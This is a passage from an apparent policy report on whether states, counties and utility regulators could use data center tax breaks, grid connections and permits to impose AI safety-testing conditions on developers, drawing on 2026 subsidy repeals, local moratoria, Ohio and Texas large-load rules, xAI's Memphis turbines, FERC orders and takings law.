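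Some opponents do object to how the AI is used. Local Progress condemns the use of data centers for police surveillance and deportations. It responds by helping localities stop or slow data center construction, which would also keep out harmless uses. A city that wanted a data center's tax revenue but not customers who use it for surveillance or deportations would need a contract term restricting who can use it, and a way to enforce that term against companies that never signed the contract.

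### Reaching the developer behind the building

Lancium owns the Abilene campus and leases part of it to Crusoe, according to Develop Abilene. The chain of companies runs from Lancium through Crusoe and Oracle to OpenAI. The development corporation's first partnership, in 2021, was with Lancium, so a promise about AI testing in that deal would have had to pass through three more contracts to reach OpenAI.

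A government can get around this by attaching the condition to what happens at the site, whoever does it. Haskell County's job target already works this way, because it counts workers whether the owner, an affiliate or a contractor employs them. The county could similarly raise the annual payment if any tenant trained a large model there without an agreed test, which would give the owner a reason to write the requirement into its leases. A host government could also ask the AI developer to sign a guarantee like the one in Racine County's deal with Foxconn, where an affiliate of the local company guaranteed part of the debt.

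Both methods work better when the tenant is known. A builder that signs before it has a tenant can't say what the tenant will accept, and any extra requirement makes the building harder to lease. Lenders would also dislike an abatement that a tenant's conduct could reduce. In cloud computing, a company like Oracle can also rent the same machines to many customers, and the building's owner may never learn what they run.

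The government would also have to check compliance. WEDC could verify Foxconn's jobs by counting its employees. Haskell County has the right to inspect the data center site, but an inspector would see racks of servers and could not tell which models they were training. A county would need reports from the developer or an outside evaluator, and it would have to get the right to those reports before it granted the abatement.

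## The 2026 retreat from subsidies and the spread of moratoria

In 2026 several states cut their tax breaks for data centers without any agreement among them. Each risked losing projects to states that kept theirs, but that fear was not strong enough to stop them. Counties face the same problem when they ask for reports about the AI in a data center, because a county can insist only if it is prepared to lose the project.

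### How many states cut back

Bloomberg Tax reports that 28 of the 38 states with data center tax incentives considered bills in 2026 to reduce or end them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which uses a broader definition of subsidy, counts at least 25 of 40 states. Bills passed in eight states and failed in 17.

Only Maine ended its data center subsidies entirely. Its new law, LD 713, closes the state's business development tax programs to data centers, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, from the Office of Governor Janet Mills. Other states made narrower changes. Alabama shortened the period in which a company can use its tax breaks, and Oregon paused subsidies while it studies them. The governors of Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts paused their states' programs, and Nebraska's governor excluded data centers from the state's main business incentive program.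 CBPP, which wants the subsidies ended, warns that a governor's pause is temporary and less durable than a law.

A fifth of the states with subsidies restricted them by law, and most of those states kept some subsidies. Bloomberg Tax expects incentives to remain a key development tool, with more fights over them in 2027.

### Virginia taxed existing sites, and Arizona stopped subsidizing new ones

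Virginia's Senate wanted to end the sales tax exemption in 2027 instead of 2035. The House of Delegates wanted to extend it to 2050 with far stricter environmental rules, according to DC Byte's *What New Taxes Mean for Virginia’s Data Center Market* (2026). Governor Abigail Spanberger said the state had to honor its existing agreements, according to WTOP's *With budget deadline looming, Virginia lawmakers remain at odds* (2026). The dispute threatened to cause the first government shutdown in Virginia's history. In June the two chambers agreed to keep the exemption and tax data centers' electricity.

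The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026, until July 1, 2028. (Robinson's figure of 11 cents is a mistake.) The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators, according to Andrews's *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk* (2026). State finance staff expect the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in the first year, so the tax recovers at most a little under half of it. The share would be lower if the exemption costs $1.6 billion, the 2025 figure in Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026).

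The tax is small for a single company. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would owe about $96 million, roughly 1 percent of the $8.5 billion annual cost in Epoch AI's model. At the average American sales tax rate, the exemption would save a site as expensive as Stargate Abilene about twenty times the tax in its first year. The cap also limits what the state can gain from growth. Once Virginia's data centers together use an average of about 6.2 gigawatts, the cap takes effect and each new site lowers the effective rate for all the others.

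Uptime Institute interprets the tax as a way to preserve incentives for new investment while collecting more from sites already in operation. This is close to what the obsolescing bargain predicts, since a company choosing a site still gets the exemption, while one that has already built has to pay more. The tax also covers power that operators generate themselves. A project that breaks ground now might pay very little, since the tax lapses in mid-2028 unless legislators renew it.

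Arizona did roughly the reverse. Its budget blocks new sales tax exemptions for three years but keeps existing ones (Kirwan, 2026, *Kavanagh Defends Data Center Tax-Break Freeze in Budget Deal*). *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026) reports that the freeze lasts through 2029 and followed public opposition to proposed projects. A company now choosing between Arizona and a state with an exemption faces a real cost difference, so Arizona is a better test than Virginia of whether a state can stop competing on subsidies and still attract data centers.

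North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, asked legislators to phase out all exemptions for large data centers by 2032. The industry replied that this would signal to investors that the state was "closed for business." The budget deal legislators reached in July would end one tax break, on electricity, worth about $20 million a year, and keep at least two others (Skibell 2026, *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax*). CBPP lists North Carolina among the states where repeal failed. Legislators there turned a bill to repeal data center subsidies into one that would repeal property tax exemptions for solar energy.

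Washington State's exemption for replacement servers ended in July. Governor Bob Ferguson has since proposed ending the rest of the exemption in a budget for 2027 to 2029 that the legislature has yet to consider. Under his plan, which Robinson describes, developers would pay for the power they use, meet water standards and publish their energy and water use, and public agencies could no longer sign nondisclosure agreements about data centers. A Republican state senator, Drew MacEwen, called the plan a neon sign telling business it is not welcome. More than 100 organizations that want a moratorium said the plan fell far short.

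### Pennsylvania's repeal and Maine's moratorium

Pennsylvania has kept its tax exemption for data centers, even though both chambers of its legislature voted to repeal it in June 2026. The House vote was 197 to 5, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). In the Senate, 44 of 50 members voted for a package that included repeal, and the other six told reporters they supported ending the exemption but disliked the rest of the package, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. state lawmakers found common ground on this data center policy* (2026). No repeal bill reached the governor, and the budget only required data centers above 10 megawatts to report their energy and water use (Huangpu, *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched*, 2026).

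The Democratic House passed a standalone repeal. The Republican Senate voted for repeal as part of a package that also expanded a tax credit for private school scholarships and ended a state tax on electricity sales, according to Spotlight PA (2026). The electricity tax cut alone would have cost $1.7 billion in its first year. State Senator Katie Muth, one of four senators who opposed the exemption when it passed in 2021, suspected that many colleagues had voted for repeal for "show."

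Fear of competition from other states may also have played a part. The state chamber of commerce told House members that repeal would put Pennsylvania at a "competitive disadvantage" and would signal that the state changes its rules after companies have invested. But it's hard to tell how much this mattered, because a legislator who privately agreed with the chamber could vote for repeal and still expect the exemption to survive. In November, *What to know about Pennsylvania's data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026) still described repeal as a possibility.

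The day before the repeal vote, the House had also passed a plan from Governor Josh Shapiro that would keep the exemption but give it only to developers who meet environmental and transparency standards. The state's building trades council, which represents construction unions, supported the plan and warned against a moratorium. The Virginia House had also tried to use its tax break to improve developers' conduct, through its extension to 2050. Neither proposal became law.

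Maine's legislature passed a moratorium that would have stopped permits for data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. Its supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Mills supported a moratorium in principle but wanted an exception for a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided about 22 percent of the town's tax base. The project's backers expected at least 100 permanent jobs, and the town had worked on it for two years. Mills vetoed the moratorium rather than turn away a data center that a poor town wanted, but on the same day she signed LD 713, which repealed state tax incentives for the industry.

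### New York and the local moratoria

New York became the first state with a statewide moratorium on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more until a state agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). In May, companies had pending requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data center load to the state's grid, as Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026) reports.

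Few states seem eager to follow New York. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, counted fourteen legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers, but found that local governments had enacted most of the restrictions in force.

Those local restrictions multiplied during the year. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported that there had been more than 300 bans or moratoria from 2023 to the end of June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026. In October, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (KGTV, 2026) reported pauses in nearly 500 towns, cities and counties. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans that local governments in California had passed or proposed since June.

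Voters have favored tighter control of data centers even more consistently than councils have. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, cites Ballotpedia's count of 47 local measures decided by November 4. In 46 of them, voters either adopted a restriction or rejected a proposal that would have encouraged data centers.

Most of the measures Greenwood describes are short. Marshalltown, Iowa, paused applications for four months. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6 to 6 council vote, and the council then passed a 135-day one by 7 to 5. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. Boise adopted a moratorium in November although it had no applications for the "mega data centers" the moratorium covers. Acting before any developer appears has become common, according to Data Center Watch.

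Tilton (2026) found in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while new facilities are going to rural ones. A city gives up little by banning data centers if nobody has proposed to build one there.

### Whether projects moved

The industry predicted losses nearly everywhere. In Virginia, the Data Center Coalition said the electricity tax would "drive away investment and job creation." But companies and their allies made these predictions while legislators were deciding, when a threat was most likely to influence them.

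The best evidence on the effects of moratoria comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries and checked the affected projects one by one. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity is in places with moratoria, but only about 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, is likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The firm expects 38 gigawatts to come online across the country in 2027. Most moratoria do not delay projects because they do not cover the site, do not affect the permit the project needs, or end before they matter.

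That estimate leaves out a pause by the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. Texas is one of the main locations for AI data centers, so the total effect of government restrictions could be considerably larger. The estimate is also a forecast of delays, and it doesn't count projects that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

Earlier numbers also show more delays than cancellations. In February, the research firm Sightline listed nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had run late. Claims that half of the capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation are weak evidence of the effect of local opposition. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces them to a Bloomberg article about shortages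 of electrical equipment.

Displacement means that a project goes elsewhere because one place refused it or set stricter terms. These counts don't measure displacement because they don't track where a delayed or canceled project goes next. A company that drops a site in one county may build in the next county, in another state or nowhere. If projects only move to the next county, the state keeps its leverage even though individual towns lose theirs.

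No one has shown that costs have risen as the industry warned. Collins (2026) reported in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that losing the exemptions could raise the cost of a new data center by upwards of 7 percent. That is believable because it is close to the sales tax itself, which comes to 5.8 percent of the first-year investment in Walczak's model facility and would be a larger share in a building full of expensive AI chips. But the 2026 changes have made few new projects pay the tax. Virginia kept its exemption, Washington has so far ended only the part for replacement servers, and Arizona's freeze began in June.

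By early December, the changes in Virginia, Washington and New York had been in force for about five months. Companies take longer than that to arrange power and permits for a single site, so the sites they announced in the autumn mostly reflect decisions made before the changes. Arizona's exemptions for earlier projects will make the effects even harder to measure. A useful comparison would follow announcements in Arizona and its neighbors through 2028 or so and account for how quickly each state can supply power.

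Early in 2026 Microsoft said it would stop asking local governments for property tax breaks on its data centers. This is consistent with the Brookings finding that companies building for their own use depend little on incentives. But the pledge did not cover state sales tax exemptions, which are usually worth more.

### The reasons officials gave

Officials who restricted data centers, or tried to, gave similar reasons. The table's sources are Greenwood for the four cities, Andrews for Virginia, Robinson for Washington, the governor's office for Maine, and ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large-Scale Data Centers* for New York.

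| Place | Measure | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Pause on state permits | Energy demand, water, air quality, noise |
| Maine | Moratorium, vetoed | Environment, electricity rates |
| Virginia | Electricity tax | Industry's "fair share" of taxes, families' costs |
| Washington | Proposed end of last exemption | Affordable energy, taxpayers' money, environment, transparency |
| Boise | Moratorium | Electricity, water, land, noise, heat, emissions |
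| Memphis | 135-day pause | Electricity, backup generators, water, air quality, traffic, emergency services |
| Marshalltown | Four-month pause | Electricity, water, noise, emergency response, transportation |
| Edmond | Extended pause | Time to assess land use and possible rules |

AI safety is not among the reasons in any of the eight. It is also missing from CBPP's list of reasons states tried to end subsidies, which are lost revenue, weak community protections, consumers' energy costs and environmental damage. Legislators in 41 states introduced more than 300 data center bills in 2026, almost double the number in 2025, and CBPP describes them as mostly about the grid, electricity bills, transparency, health and the environment. A bill in Congress for a national moratorium is unusual in raising AI safety.

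When state politicians mentioned AI itself, they sometimes cited it as a reason to build. Manuel Guzman, one of the five Pennsylvania representatives who voted against repeal, spoke of a "cold war" with other countries over AI. In Washington, the president of Washington AI Resistance asked for a pause because of the costs to communities, and did not mention dangerous models in the remarks that Robinson quotes.

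Stated reasons don't always match motives. A council that pauses zoning applications has to justify the pause on land-use grounds, so a member who worries mainly about AI might talk about water instead. Some residents surely oppose data centers because they dislike how the AI will be used. But a concern that officials leave out of the ordinance is unlikely to lead to a safety condition.

Competition can't explain why these cities left out AI safety. Boise had no applications for mega data centers when its council adopted the moratorium, so it had no project to lose by raising the subject. More likely, it lacked the power to regulate AI models or nobody asked it to.

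### Racing to repel, or finding room to ask

Two theories could account for the reversal. Residents may now dislike data centers so strongly that places compete to push them onto each other, as in the model of Markusen, Morey and Olewiler. Or places may still want data centers and have found that they can attract them with smaller subsidies.

Local politics looks more like the first. Residents near a site bear the noise and construction, and data centers create few permanent jobs. Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, said that mega data centers "don't belong anywhere in Idaho" and acted because the state had no moratorium. Bans in places with no applications also fit, if officials there expect projects that other towns have refused, but they fit simple imitation just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether a town becomes more likely to adopt a ban after its neighbors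 do, beyond the national trend.

Most states seem to want better terms from data centers rather than to keep them out. Virginia kept the industry and took $600 million a year from it. Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First-in-Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* notes that the governor told the state's development agency to advise municipalities on community investment funds and wage terms, which makes sense only if the state expects to approve data centers later. Some local pauses had the same purpose. Chang reports that communities used the time to reassess their policies and negotiate benefits. Maine doesn't fit the division between states and localities, because a town there wanted a project that the legislature would have stopped.

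The auction model implies that places that still want data centers should gain bargaining power as others refuse them. So far the gain is probably small. If only 2.3 gigawatts faces delay, developers can still choose among many willing counties. Haskell County signed its contract with Crusoe in June, when there were already hundreds of local bans, and still let the company withdraw at any time until the end of 2030.

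When the pauses end, officials may have a larger opportunity to set terms for companies that want to build, and they will have public opinion behind them. New York will write its rules after its study, Edmond's council must decide by June 2027, and Virginia's electricity tax expires a year later. But what officials ask for will depend on what they have studied, and New York's study covers the grid, water, air quality and host communities.

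## Electricity supply as a source of bargaining power

The grid matters more to developers than any other subject in New York's study. A county can approve a building in months, but a power connection can take years. A utility and the state commission that regulates it usually set the terms of that connection, so they, rather than the county, hold much of a host's bargaining power over AI compute.

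### From request to connection

In most of the United States, only one company may run the wires in a given area, so a developer has to deal with that utility. The process usually goes like this:

1. The developer tells the utility how many megawatts it wants and by what date.
2. Engineers model the grid with the new customer on it and list the equipment it would need, such as a substation, transformers or a new high-voltage line.
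3. The developer signs an agreement to pay for some of that equipment.
4. The utility builds it and switches the site on, often in stages as more buildings open.

Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with a project costing billions, so a developer can apply in many places and build in one. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if the site needs a study of very fast electrical disturbances (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission [FERC], 2026).

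In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, said that the largest new data centers might wait up to seven years to connect to the grid. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia, Ohio, Pennsylvania and nearby states, expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of those. AES Ohio, a utility in the same region, forecasts enough new demand by 2032 to nearly triple its current peak.

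Utilities owned by cities or by their members often set their own terms without oversight from state utility commissions. FERC regulates wholesale power sales and long-distance transmission, but it has little authority over the separate grid that serves most of Texas. The six grid operators that FERC regulates serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026).

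### How strongly power decides location

Nearly all developers and their consultants rank power first, but statistical evidence for this is thin. Ma cites other work for that ranking and estimates instead whether new power plants follow data centers. When a county's data center floor area grows about 2.7-fold, the county adds roughly 3 megawatts of generating capacity, or 2 megawatts if extreme values are trimmed.

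Ma gets a similar result using the previous year's floor area, and concludes that plentiful power is not the main reason data centers go where they do. The data can't support that conclusion because they count new power plants in a county, while a data center can draw on plants several counties away if the lines between them have room. Developers look for spare capacity on the grid, which Ma doesn't measure.

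Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that states with lower electricity prices gained more data center capacity. They suggest that developers may also prefer utilities that connect customers quickly, but call this speculative and do not test it.

Watten and Blanford estimate that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4 percent, because a utility can spread the fixed cost of its system over more sales. On that estimate, data centers lowered the average household's rates by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. Both work for EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund, and their statistical method relies on a fairly weak link between data centers and a 1947 highway plan. They warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect. If they are right about the past, a state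 commission had good reason to welcome data centers until recently, because turning them away would have meant giving up lower household rates.

Developers' willingness to pay to avoid waiting for a grid connection is better evidence. Many now build their own gas plants, which are usually an expensive way to power a site that could eventually connect to the grid.

### What a year of delay costs

SemiAnalysis estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year. In Epoch AI's cost model, the same gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, including about $600 million for electricity. A year's delay therefore costs a developer different amounts at different stages:

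| Stage of the project | Cost of a one-year delay for one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Nothing bought yet | $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion in lost profit |
| Buildings finished and servers sitting idle | $9.4 billion to $11.4 billion in lost revenue, after saving the electricity |

By comparison, a sales tax exemption for a site as expensive as Stargate Abilene would be worth about $1.9 billion in the first year. Connecting a site one year sooner is worth about as much as the tax break at the first stage and five or six times as much at the second. In the auction model, a place that can connect sites sooner has a larger winning margin, which gives it more room to attach conditions.

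The figures are rough. Prices for AI computing may fall as more of it comes online, and some of the lost revenue is only postponed. If power is delayed at one site, a developer with several sites can also install the servers at another. But even a quarter of the higher figure would exceed the tax break.

### Ohio's twelve-year commitments

AEP Ohio, the utility for Columbus and other parts of the state, stopped taking new data center requests in central Ohio in March 2023 because its transmission lines could not carry the added load. Developers had asked for more than 30 gigawatts. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered the company to adopt a large-load tariff, which sets special terms for very large customers.

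Under the tariff, a new data center above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The commitment lasts up to twelve years, including up to four while the site builds up to full use. The developer must also show that it can pay, and it owes a fee if it cancels. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had opposed the utility's plan.

AEP Ohio then asked developers which requests they still wanted under the new terms, and the total fell 57 percent, to about 13 gigawatts.

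Ohio probably lost far fewer data centers than the 17-gigawatt decline in requests suggests, because that total included speculative requests and duplicates of requests made elsewhere, which cost nothing to drop. We don't know how many serious projects left for other states, but the 13 gigawatts that remained were still more than five times the roughly 2.4 gigawatts that AEP Ohio thought its existing lines could serve.

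Forecasts of data center demand are also uncertain elsewhere. In autumn 2026, utilities across PJM's region lowered their forecasts, which could cut the new generating capacity that PJM planned to buy from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A state that fears losing a long queue of projects may be counting many that no one intends to build there.

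The Ohio terms are community conditions because they protect other customers from paying for lines that a data center never uses. They cost serious developers little, since a company that plans to run a site at full power for twelve years already expects to pay for that power. A condition that was expensive for serious developers might have had a different result.

### Texas and the remote switch

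Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, covers customers with demand of 75 megawatts or more on the state's main grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Applicants for a grid connection must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request they have made elsewhere in Texas.

The law also provides for curtailment, which means making a customer cut its electricity use at certain times:

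- A site that connects after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect it remotely when ERCOT orders blackouts to save the grid.
- ERCOT can order a site whose backup generators cover at least half its demand to switch to them or use less power. It can do so only when it has nearly run out of other options.
- ERCOT can pay large customers that volunteer to cut their use before an emergency.

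Requests to connect kept growing after the law passed. ERCOT was tracking 63 gigawatts of them at the end of 2024 and more than 220 gigawatts a year later. The law did not drive developers away in large numbers, but the growth is weak evidence that they accept curtailment, since regulators had not finished writing the detailed rules and the total includes many projects that will never be built.

A remote power switch lets a public authority stop a large AI site within minutes, which no zoning officer can do. Texas law allows this only during a grid emergency, so the state would need a new law to use the switch against a dangerous model.

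A power cut is also a crude way to control an AI developer. It stops everything on the site, including work for customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous model. Backup generators could keep the site running unless the shutoff order also covered them, and the developer may have a copy of the model in another state.

SPP has similar rules in its region. Customers above 50 megawatts that connect to its high-voltage lines must allow remote disconnection, report their electricity use in real time, and not raise or lower it by more than 20 megawatts a minute. These data show how heavily a site is being used but would not show a regulator which model it was training.

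### Ways around the utility

A developer that can't wait for full service can accept partial service. SPP offers large customers power whenever the grid has some to spare, for up to seven years, while they arrange permanent supply. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a data center in PJM that gets most of its power from a plant next door could contract for less grid service and avoid some of the delay. These developers accept a condition, the grid operator's right to interrupt their service, in return for connecting sooner.

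A developer can also generate power on site, usually with gas turbines. Stargate Abilene has a 360-megawatt gas plant in addition to its grid connection. A site that uses no grid power may not need to deal with the utility commission, but it still needs an air pollution permit, normally from a state or local agency. It also needs turbines, and manufacturers have sold much of their production years ahead.

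A third option is to choose an area where the rules are looser, such as one whose utility sets its own terms. Some states have made their main rules easier to avoid, as Utah did in 2025 with a law that lets customers needing 100 megawatts or more buy power from suppliers other than the regular utility. The federal orders of 2026 do not bind utilities outside the grid operators' regions, as Linklaters points out, so they leave out much of the Southeast.

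### xAI on both sides of a state line

In June 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a closed appliance factory in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, for a data center called Colossus, which was running by September. The local grid could not supply it that fast. Memphis's city-owned utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation whose board has to approve very large customers. The board did not approve 150 megawatts for xAI until November. The state utility commission had no role in the decision.

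xAI made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the position that turbines staying less than a year did not need one. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, had counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue under the federal Clean Air Act. On July 2 the department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. The permit sets emission limits and expires on January 2, 2027.

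In 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the border from Memphis, and began running turbines there to power xAI's second Memphis data center. Mississippi's environmental regulators let temporary turbines run for up to a year without a permit. In January 2026 Governor Tate Reeves announced that xAI would open a data center in Southaven as well, investing more than $20 billion and receiving exemptions from several state taxes.

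The next month the NAACP gave notice of a second lawsuit, over 27 turbines operating in Southaven without permits. In March Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines, with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, over residents' objections. The NAACP sued xAI in federal court in April. The new permit doesn't settle whether the company broke the law by running turbines before it had one.

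The case clearly shows a developer using a state border, but it is not good evidence of displacement, because Memphis had also been lenient and the servers stayed there. The border let xAI choose a second regulator for the power plant while keeping the data center close to its first one. If Shelby County had insisted on permits from the start, xAI could still have generated the power in Mississippi, and the county would have had no say over turbines whose exhaust can blow across the state line.

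The Clean Air Act applied to xAI on both sides of the state border. Pressure to enforce it came mainly from private groups, because both local regulators had interpreted their rules in xAI's favor. Opponents were concerned about smog and the health of people living near the turbines, especially in the mainly Black neighborhoods of southwest Memphis. The permits cover the turbines' emissions, so a regulator could not easily have used them to control what xAI's models do.

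### What the federal regulator decided in 2026

States have traditionally regulated how large customers connect to the grid, because those customers buy power at retail. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a rule that would give the federal government authority over connections to transmission lines for customers above 20 megawatts.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each of the six grid operators to either defend its existing rules for large customers or propose new ones, and set the threshold for large customers at 50 megawatts. Sorg and Paullin reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law that the form of the orders protected FERC, for now, from lawsuits over its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique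 in New Data Center Orders*, 2026).

The orders divide the work as follows:

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| How to study whether the transmission grid can serve a large customer | FERC |
| Transmission rates, including the cost of upgrades | FERC |
| Terms and prices of retail service | State |
| Which companies may sell power to the customer | State |
| Where the data center goes, and its construction | State and local governments |

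FERC followed this division in two other decisions. In March it denied a complaint in which PJM's independent market monitor sought to establish that PJM could refuse large customers, as RTO Insider reported. In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power first to large customers without matching new generation during a shortage. The plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The decision left the issue largely to states, as *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (SEJ, 2026) noted.

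FERC therefore took little authority from the states in 2026. It firmly claimed authority over one step, the transmission study, which a state can't slow down to win concessions from a developer. The states kept the decisions that matter most for setting conditions on developers. FERC could still go further because it left the proposal for a national rule open. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the grid operators failed to act.

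The orders could still weaken host governments by making fast connections less rare. FERC wants grid operators to finish their studies within 60 to 90 days. PJM has since proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, found that the operators' plans differ, so some regions may speed up more than others. A place that can offer power in two years has a strong position when its rivals need six, but it has to compete on taxes and terms again if every region needs two. Faster studies alone won't close the gap, though, because substations and power plants still take years to build.

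### Could a utility commission require AI safety testing?

A commission that tried to make electric service depend on a developer testing its models for dangerous abilities would face three legal problems in addition to any constitutional ones.

A monopoly utility usually has a duty to serve any customer in its area who accepts reasonable terms. It can ask a customer to wait or to pay for a new line, but refusing power because of what the customer does with its computers is much harder to justify.

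Utility law also bans undue discrimination, so a utility must treat customers alike unless they differ in a way that matters to the service. A large-load tariff can meet this standard because a 500-megawatt customer that leaves early exposes everyone else to the cost of unused lines. But a 500-megawatt data center that trains advanced AI models costs the utility the same to serve as one that stores video, so a testing requirement for the first alone looks discriminatory. Applying the requirement to both would avoid that objection but would make little sense for the one storing video.

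The last problem is that a commission has only the powers its legislature gave it. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that FERC's predecessor could not forbid job discrimination by the companies it regulated, even though the law told it to serve the public interest. The Court reasoned that "public interest" in a utility statute refers to the purposes of that statute, mainly plentiful supplies at reasonable prices. The agency could still stop companies from charging customers for the costs of illegal discrimination.

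State courts can read their own statutes differently, and some states give their commissions broader goals. But a safety condition goes further than what the NAACP sought, because the AI developer is the utility's customer, not the company the commission regulates.

A commission might get around this by tying its condition to reliability. AI sites can change their power use abruptly, and an attacker who took over a gigawatt data center could disturb the grid. Rules on sudden changes in power use and on the security of a site's electrical controls would therefore fit a commission's usual purposes. These rules might make a site more secure, but they would not require anyone to test a model.

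Regulators are also starting to keep records of who runs data centers. In October 2026 FERC approved PJM's registry of large customers. The same month, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, asked FERC to let it register the owners and operators of "computational loads," according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. These records would help a government find the company responsible for a site, although a building's operator may not be the developer training models in it.

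The most direct way for a state to use grid connection to govern AI is for its legislature to change the law. Texas has already made connection for customers above 75 megawatts depend on rules that did not exist two years earlier. It could also require operators to prove that their models have been independently tested, and have an agency with AI expertise, rather than the utility commission, judge the proof. Developers could respond by generating their own power or training in another state, and xAI's turbines in Southaven suggest that some would. A state that could connect them years sooner than its rivals would have the best chance of keeping them.

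Without such a law, a utility commission probably lacks the power to put a safety condition in a tariff, even if it is willing to lose projects. The absence of a condition is therefore weak evidence about the effects of competition between states.

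## Which government may legally impose which condition

Counties and cities face legal limits much like those on utility commissions. State legislatures have far more power over AI developers, and Congress has even more, including the power to stop states and counties from using theirs. Legal limits alone can usually explain why a county's permit lacks a safety condition, but they usually can't explain why a state's tax exemption lacks one.

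### What a county can demand in return for a permit

A city or county has only the powers that its state gives it. Some states grant localities broad "home rule" over local affairs. Others, including Virginia, follow Dillon's rule, under which a locality may do only what state law expressly allows or necessarily implies. In both kinds of state, localities attach conditions to permits mainly under zoning laws, which regulate land use.

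The Takings Clause of the U.S. Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take, and it also limits permit conditions. The California Coastal Commission would let the owners of a beachfront house replace it with a larger one only if they let the public cross their beach. The Supreme Court rejected this condition in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) because a condition needs an "essential nexus," a real connection to the problem that would justify refusing the permit. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that a condition must be roughly proportional to the project's impact. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), it applied both tests to demands for money, and to permits that a government refuses because the owner rejected its demand.

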